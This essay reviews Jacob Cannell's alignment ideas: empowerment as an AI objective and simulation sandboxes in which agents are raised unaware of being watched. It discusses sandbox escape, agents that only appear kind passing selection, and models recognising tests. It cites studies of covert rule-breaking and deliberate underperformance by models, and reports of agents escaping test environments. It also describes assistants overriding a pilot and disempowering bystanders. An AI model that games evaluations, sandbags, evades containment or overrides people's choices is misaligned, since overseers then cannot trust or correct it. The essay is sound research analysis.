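Critics replied that Cannell was using the wrong measure. A commenter called TekhneMakre imagined two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. In a population that has filled its habitat, A spreads to everyone and B disappears, even if this drives the species extinct. Natural selection therefore favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and people plainly don't try to maximise the relative frequency of their genes, since hardly any men pay to become sperm donors. Cannell answered that selection also acts on whole organisms and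 species, and that on any reasonable measure humans have not failed.

TekhneMakre is right about how selection mostly works, but Cannell is right that the outcome was far from a total loss. Still, avoiding extinction is a low standard. One commenter agreed that humans had met it, but added that they might still fail if they later copy their minds into computers and give up DNA. When Cannell said he hoped humanity would eventually move beyond reproducing forever, a critic pointed out that this hope is a case of misalignment with evolution. Few people would be reassured by an AI that similarly kept humans alive for a while and then turned to something it preferred.

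Pope (2023) takes a third position in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. Animals take billions of learning steps in a lifetime, and nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, so evolution's sudden jump in ability had causes specific to evolution. If so, the analogy offers little support for either Soares's or Cannell's view.

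The 2023 essay defends the less relevant half of the original claim. The large human population shows that intelligence didn't stop people from having children. But Cannell's design needs people to care about others, including those much weaker than they are, and population size is little evidence of that. He wants to copy the brain at its best ("Von Neumann meets Jesus"), and compares people who fall short to a broken laptop, which is no evidence that computers don't work. This is reasonable if researchers can find out what makes the best people different, but nobody has yet.

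### Empowerment

An agent that will eventually serve others needs some reason to act while it is still learning who they are. Cannell gives it a drive for its own empowerment, which means, loosely, having many options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed the measure as a general-purpose substitute for utility functions that designers must tailor to each case. An agent's empowerment in state s is the maximum mutual information between its actions A and the later state S′:

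E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about the result from knowing the action, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a definite result, E is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach.

If an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put, its five moves in the open lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it was, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In two moves, it can reach 13 cells from the open (3.70 bits) and six from the corner (2.58 bits). A dead agent has zero empowerment. So does an agent whose only button produces one of a thousand results at random, because its actions control nothing.

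Applying the formula outside a grid raises two problems. An early version measured the agent's control over what it would later observe, so an agent could score well by standing in front of a mirror. Measuring its control over the state of the world instead fixes this. The harder problem is that the formula counts every possible action, including ones the agent could never work out. Some string of characters you could type would unlock billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the formula treats that money as nearly yours. Cannell thinks practical versions must count only what an agent could realistically do.

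Cannell believes brains rely on a drive for empowerment because the world gives so little feedback about what ultimately matters. A child would have to wait decades for a reward based on reproduction, whereas knowledge, skill and allies help with almost any later goal. The agents in his design also start by pursuing their own empowerment, and they learn to model others as they do so. Proxy matching connects those models to their motivation, and control gradually passes from the selfish drive to the altruistic one. An agent that switches too early may learn too little or misunderstand others, but if it switches too late, it is already powerful and selfish.

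Cannell would ultimately have the AI maximise people's empowerment, meaning their future options, more than their particular values. A selfish and an altruistic AI could then share nearly all their machinery and differ only in whose options they score. He also thinks empowerment is a safer target than a detailed model of our values, because our values change over time and the model would be slightly wrong, with errors that grow as the AI plans further ahead. More options are useful to nearly everyone, whatever they turn out to want. More formally, suppose a person's total utility is the sum of βᵗV(wₜ), where V is the value of the world at time t and β is how much each time step counts relative to the one before. Cannell claims that as β approaches 1, the best plan for V becomes the best plan for acquiring power.

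This seems right about the beginning of the plan. Someone saving for a distant goal and someone who simply likes money will both start by saving. Their behavior differs when the first one reaches the goal and spends the money.

### Would it let us use our options?

This is Byrnes's main objection. Suppose people would use their power to create a future of friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that only wants them to have power has no interest in that future. It would rather they never "cash in" their power and, worse, would prefer people who don't want to.

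Cannell accepted that an AI focused purely on long-term empowerment would always favour saving over spending. He would add a learned model of people's short-term values and a learned discount schedule for how much they care about sooner and later outcomes. He also suggested a handover date. If the AI's goal is to maximise our empowerment in 2048, it has no reason to care what we do with that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem he had raised. But until 2048 the AI would still have a reason to stop people from spending. Cannell would generalise the fixed date to a continuous schedule, and the whole approach would then depend on learning that schedule correctly.

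Commenters on the empowerment essay gave examples of people knowingly reducing their options, such as tourists who go down in a submarine or protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. JenniferRM asked what an AI that maximized her empowerment would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains and skiing on Saturn's moons, she decided to end her life. Cannell said an AI that cared only about her empowerment would not want her to. He later argued that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, since most suicidal people would rather be rid of their suffering. That may be true, but JenniferRM was describing a considered choice, and she objected to having to overpower the AI or bargain with it before she could act on that choice.

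Byrnes also worries that the AI would change what people want. Some futuristic system of automatic contracts might coordinate people better than trust and friendship do. An AI that wanted people empowered could install that system and remove their feelings of friendship as unnecessary, which Byrnes doesn't want even if it works. Cannell gave three reasons to doubt this would happen: the model of short-term values would include friendship, the designers would control the discount schedule, and the AI would use a conservative definition of "humanity" that rules out changing people very much. But he had conceded in his essay that optimising only for empowerment might eventually "strip away some of our human values".

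These replies make the proposal safer but remove much of its appeal. Cannell had argued that an AI "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values", but a designer has to say what matters about us in order to say which changes would stop us being the people the AI is meant to empower. Byrnes suspects that once the additions are good enough, the empowerment part will be unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish would give them power anyway, as a means.

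### Experiments with assistants

Cannell cites a test of the idea by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant in a simple grid world maximised the number of states another agent could reach, without knowing that agent's goal. The assistant learned to open a door for the other agent, and to get out of its way when a reward lay at the end of a tunnel. When the assistant planned only a short distance ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have had fewer immediate options inside.

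A commenter on Cannell's essay described a similar failure in a game where a person tries to land a spacecraft with an AI co-pilot. Giving some weight to the person's empowerment helped, but with too much weight the co-pilot overrode the pilot and hovered, since a craft in the air has more options than one on the ground. Cannell blamed how the weight was set and how short the game was. He said that with limited fuel and a mission to follow, landing would preserve more options than hovering. He is probably right about the game, but the AI would still let the pilot land only if landing led to more options later.

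Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help programmers. They reasoned that a person writing routine code has little influence over what comes next, because anyone could predict it, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a real choice begins. To train it, they cut human-written programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. They kept the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stayed above a threshold. With a threshold of one in eight, for example, the assistant could write 19 tokens if each had a 90 percent chance, but would stop before any token with a 10 percent chance.

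They then compared the new assistant with a strong baseline in a study of 18 people, 14 of whom (78 percent) preferred the new assistant. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, participants accepted them 31 percent more often, and they later deleted 26 percent less of the text they had accepted. In a separate test with a language model playing the programmer, the assistant raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192 percent, nearly tripling it, compared with a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

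These are good results for a method that needs no ratings from users. They are weaker evidence for empowerment as a goal, because an assistant that writes only what it can confidently predict would probably be less annoying whether or not empowerment is the right goal. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant to behave usefully, but it has no model of the person's future, let alone a motive to improve it, so it is not the caring agent Cannell wants.

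Training an AI to empower people is harder when more than one person is involved, because empowering one can disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds. The user and bystander walked to goals that moved whenever they reached them, and the assistant could shift boxes that blocked their paths. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the worlds, depending on the conditions.

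The assistant had no goal of harming anyone. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't meet. They also prove a condition under which a bystander suffers a net loss. For example, suppose the assistant takes ten more actions that help the user and harm the bystander than the reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's present and future empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander ends up worse off if everything else the assistant does restores less than 2 bits. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and the rate of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout.

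Cannell anticipated part of this problem. He said that maximising one person's empowerment could be "a tragic failure" and proposed empowering humanity, or agents in general, though he wasn't sure how to add people's empowerment together. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines the power of a whole population, across people and over time, according to explicit standards of fairness. It also models how people actually behave, including their limited rationality and what they expect of others, which should help with options that exist only on paper, like the cryptocurrency. But someone still has to choose the standards of fairness, because the empowerment formula doesn't determine which ones to use. A sum would let the AI take options from one person whenever someone else gained more than that person lost, while a rule that favours the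 least powerful would forbid many of those trades.

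## Can alignment be tested in simulated worlds?

Cannell's design leaves much to trial and error, such as which innate drives to copy and when an agent should switch from seeking power for itself to caring about others. Trial and error with a powerful AI could be disastrous in the real world. He therefore wants to do it in a simbox (short for simulation sandbox), a closed virtual world where AI agents grow up without knowing that it is virtual. He points out that engineers already test cars and even nuclear weapons in simulation.

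### From 2010 to 2022

Cannell first set out the idea in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010). He wanted to raise a community of AIs that would believe, rationally, that they were human. They would not try to escape, because nothing in their experience would suggest there was anywhere to escape to. The operators could pause or rewind the world and listen to the AIs' thoughts.

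These AIs were supposed to do useful research, including on faster computers, but an AI that understands computers well may start to suspect that it lives in one. Cannell suggested splitting the work between worlds. In one, the AIs would study the brain but have only primitive computers. In another, they would study computers, but brains would appear so powerful that building an artificial one would seem a long way off.

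The post was poorly received. One commenter asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant, manipulative adult this way. Cannell replied that containing an AI that knows about its captors is a different problem from containing one that doesn't know it is in a box. If information enters the simulated world only once, when people build it, the AI has very little from which to learn about the outside. Another commenter expected the AIs to notice shortcuts in the simulated physics. Cannell answered that their senses would have developed inside the simulation, so its quirks would look natural to them. This answer is persuasive for an AI that only observes its surroundings, but less so for one whose job is to do science.

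*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposed doing this testing in stages. Developers would try each new design in a low-tech world without computers, promote the successful ones to riskier high-tech worlds, and only then move to reality. Software would record the AIs' thoughts in searchable logs.

### Raising agents in ignorance

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, the agents no longer do research for their makers. Their worlds exist to test designs for minds, so they don't need to contain computers, and the agents never learn the concepts of computation or simulation. Cannell doesn't think intelligence alone would lead them to discover that they live in a simulation. He thinks that even Einstein, had he grown up in a village around 400 BCE, might have become a philosopher like Plato but would more likely have been a farmer.

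Magic takes the place of technology in the simulated worlds. It helps the agents survive, which gives them a reason to study it and lets designers test their capacity for invention. Designers can also include magic that stands in for particular technologies. For example, a spell could represent a doomsday weapon, and a power of resurrection could represent copying minds into computers.

Cannell worries more about the agents' religious beliefs than about their escaping the simulation. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so its kindness is weak evidence that it cares about others. Human societies have repeatedly come to believe in judgement after death, which is why he says that our own world, if it is a simbox, seems poorly designed. Writers would have to give the agents a philosophy without such judgement, such as Confucianism, or a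 religion that judges people on something unrelated to altruism. The Aztecs, for example, believed that people who drowned or were killed by lightning went to a special paradise.

In 2010 Cannell had considered the opposite approach, an openly religious world in which the promise of heaven and the threat of hell would keep the AIs working. That would ruin a test of alignment, though it might be useful for getting work done. *Blog post review* takes the concern about religion as a sign that Cannell expects AIs to be too much like people, but the problem would arise with any agent that believes it is being judged, whether or not it calls the judge a god.

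Panels of human judges watch the agents in situations where one agent's choice greatly affects others, and score how well that agent serves them. The judges can also inspect an agent's memories and read its inner monologue. Later, simpler AI systems could learn to predict the judges' ratings and do much of the scoring. The agents never see their scores, so they can't learn to please the judges.

The designers see the scores, though, and will keep the designs that do well. If some designs only look kind, repeated selection will favour those too. The tests therefore depend heavily on reading the agents' thoughts, which Cannell admits may take too many resources to do for every important decision. The thoughts may also be hard to interpret. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes notes that his own inner monologue is full of made-up terms that mean nothing to anyone else.

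According to Cannell, the simplest useful simbox could be a text game in which a language model describes the world and the agents type what they do and say. A more complex one might resemble Minecraft. The most elaborate would be a complete virtual world like the one in *The Matrix*, but usually with a fantasy setting.

### The last choice

The largest simulations would end with one agent gaining power over its whole world. In Cannell's example, the winner must then choose how to use some final magic. It can die to bring all the other agents back to life and give them lasting power, or it can rule forever and leave them permanently dead. He means this to represent the choice a future AI might face between our survival and its own.

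An agent that conquers the world doesn't automatically fail the test, because a well-meaning agent might do that to stop a worse one. This is sensible, but the most important evidence then comes from a single decision at the end of a very expensive simulation. Cannell would therefore run many evaluations before that decision, starting with simple tests of empathy. He expects the scores to rise and fall as agents mature, since a selfish child can become an altruistic adult.

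He also suggests letting the other agents judge the winners. Developers would run several worlds in parallel, each with its own winner. At the end they would copy the losers, including the dead ones, out of the simulation and let them examine the different worlds and choose one to be revived in. Cannell compares this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, an economic method that measures how much one participant's choices help or harm everyone else. One advantage is that the judges have to live with the result. The test could also reveal a winner that wanted to help but misunderstood what the others wanted. But the losers might choose a world because it is comfortable, and a competent winner can make a world comfortable without caring about them.

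### One extra training run

Cannell estimated that testing designs in simboxes would add little to the cost of developing AGI. If developers need N experiments to arrive at a good design, running them all in simboxes raises the total to N+1, because they must then train the finished design on real-world knowledge. He put the extra run at 10¹⁶ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years of experience for a brain-sized network. That comes to 10²⁵ operations, which he thought would cost less than $10 million on the GPUs of the time.

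One critic objected that language models learn from text that human civilisation has already produced. Agents in a simbox can't have most of that text, so the simulation would have to reproduce the process that created it, perhaps by simulating a whole society for years. Cannell replied that video games already come with invented histories and books, and that an agent would need only about 20 years of experience. Developers could shorten this about a hundredfold by running many copies in parallel and pooling what they learn.

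He told the critic to forget language models and think of DeepMind's route to AGI, in which agents learn in increasingly complex games. Those agents would be in something like a simbox anyway, so keeping them there would require little extra. But the leading models of 2026 grew out of systems that learned from internet text. To use a simbox, their developers would have to give up most of that text, which is a much greater sacrifice than one extra run.

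The agents also need other agents to interact with. Cannell estimates that a large group of GPUs could run hundreds of them at once, but this holds only if they share most of their skills and memories. To stop near-identical minds from meeting, he would run 100 copies of each mind, each in a different world. Because the copies share skills and memories, each would seem to learn almost 100 times too fast and might experience the others' memories as dreams.

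*Blog post review* doubts that this would be enough. The reviewer thinks a small village could expose many kinds of psychopath, but that showing how an AI treats outsiders would take a larger society. An agent in a small, poor world might also be less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world seems vast, the agent may try to use more resources than the simulation can provide. Cannell answered that games already generate huge worlds with little computing power and fill them with simple characters. He saw no reason why testing alignment should need more realism than developing intelligence, but agreed that it needs enough agents and variety among them.

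The reviewer was fairly confident that researchers could keep an AI inside a simbox if this was their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen when containment had to be balanced against other goals. The reviewer liked the idea but expected it to fail by default, either because computing costs would make it uncompetitive or because developers would release their AI after too little testing.

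### What people would owe the agents

In 2010 a commenter pointed out that Cannell was proposing to put "an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain". He replied that he had not considered the moral implications. By 2022 he had suggested that developers could try to avoid pain in the simulations, or fake it, and could save every agent that might matter morally and revive it later. Saving one would take about ten terabytes of storage, which at the time cost around $100 a year. If computers eventually match the brain's efficiency, running a mind would take about $10 of electricity a year. A hundred billion revived agents would then cost about a trillion dollars a year, well within the world's present income.

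Cannell thinks we should treat simulated agents as we would want to be treated in their place, but that avoiding human extinction comes first for now. Archiving the agents would make their deaths less final, but it would do little about what happens to them before they die. The tests he describes involve harsh worlds in which agents fight to survive. Making the pain fake would help, but no one knows how to do that without also changing how agents respond to each other's distress, which is what the test is meant to measure.

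### The design that nobody has tested

Byrnes calls simbox testing "an excellent idea" and wants people to start building the software for it now. He disagrees with Cannell about how much the results would prove. If developers have a good theory of why their AI should be aligned, they can use a simbox to look for the failures the theory predicts. Without such a theory, they can only adjust the design until the agents behave well and hope that the good behavior carries over to reality.

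Relying on simbox tests is risky because of distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and real use. Cannell would normally release the design, not the agents raised in the simbox. The final AI would start from scratch and learn about the modern world, so the same training procedure might produce kind agents in the simbox and a dangerous one outside. The ignorance that keeps agents from escaping also makes the test less realistic. Byrnes particularly worries about the change from agents that have never heard of computation to agents that understand it.

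Cannell replied that the difference between people born in 0 AD and people born in 2000 AD "seems fairly inconsequential for human alignment", and that any useful design should cope with such a mild change at least as well as a human brain does. He added that a simbox could include analogues of technological ideas if necessary. The comparison is fair in that both groups start life with much the same brain and grow up with different knowledge. But the final AI will learn that it is a program that others can edit and that can copy itself. People born in 2000 made no such discovery about themselves, and no agent in the low-tech worlds will have had the chance to react to one.

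Byrnes also noted that a simbox would contain no real humans. Cannell said that once the agents reach human level, they are human equivalents themselves. But an agent may care about others built like itself and still not care about humans.

Cannell has two better answers. He says the simulated worlds should vary more widely than reality rather than copy it, so that the real world falls within their range. He also says developers could first raise the final AI in the kind of early environment that had worked in the simbox, then introduce it to the real world gradually instead of putting it straight onto the internet. Both would reduce the shift, but neither lets the agents first learn what they are in a safe setting.

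Another gap is self-improvement. A critic asked how a simbox could test an agent that makes itself smarter, for example by brewing a potion that doubles its intelligence. The developers can't give it better algorithms than they have. Cannell suggested upgrading agents partway through as new algorithms become available, and using a potion to explain the change within the story. That would test how an agent handles a modest gain in intelligence, but not a leap beyond anything the developers know how to build.

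Cannell accepts that developers will mostly have to settle for testing without a full theory, since that is how deep learning advanced. Byrnes thinks Cannell has more theory than he gives himself credit for, including quite specific ideas about how his agents would come to care about others and how this could go wrong. Testers could use those ideas to decide where to look for problems.

The lack of guarantees is clearest in Cannell's comparison of his plan with the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for safe AI that also relies on large simulations but emphasises formal verification, or mathematical proof, of the physical models. Cannell's simulations draw more on video games and aim for speed and scale. He described his plan as the quicker one, suited to a world where AGI arrives soon. It would produce powerful agents that love humanity and act independently, but they probably couldn't prove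 that their actions would achieve any formally stated goal.

### Models that know about tests

In 2015 Cannell wrote that the code in a sandbox should not be aware of the sandbox, and added, "If you violate this principle then you have already failed." Current practice violates it from the start, because leading language models learn from the internet, which contains a great deal about computers, simulations and AI testing.

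In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

Models' ability to recognise tests affects their behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was testing their alignment, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Schoen and colleagues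 therefore couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Cannell foresaw the same problem with simulated agents whose religion leads them to believe they are being judged, though the models in this study were correct that they were being tested.

Containment has not been reliable either: in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments.

The closest thing yet to a mind raised in ignorance may be Ranke-4B, a family of language models that the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues trained from scratch on old texts. The texts for the earliest version stop at 1913, before electronic computers. This suggests that developers can keep modern knowledge out of a model by choosing its training data carefully. But these are small models that predict text, not agents raised among others. Writing from before 1913 is also full of the idea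 of divine judgement, which Cannell wants to keep out.

Nobody is known to have built a simbox of Cannell's kind. The text-game version looks feasible, since the training data for the language model that runs the world can include information about computers. The hard part is building the players, which would need to be generally capable without having learned from the internet. No developer has yet produced an agent like that.
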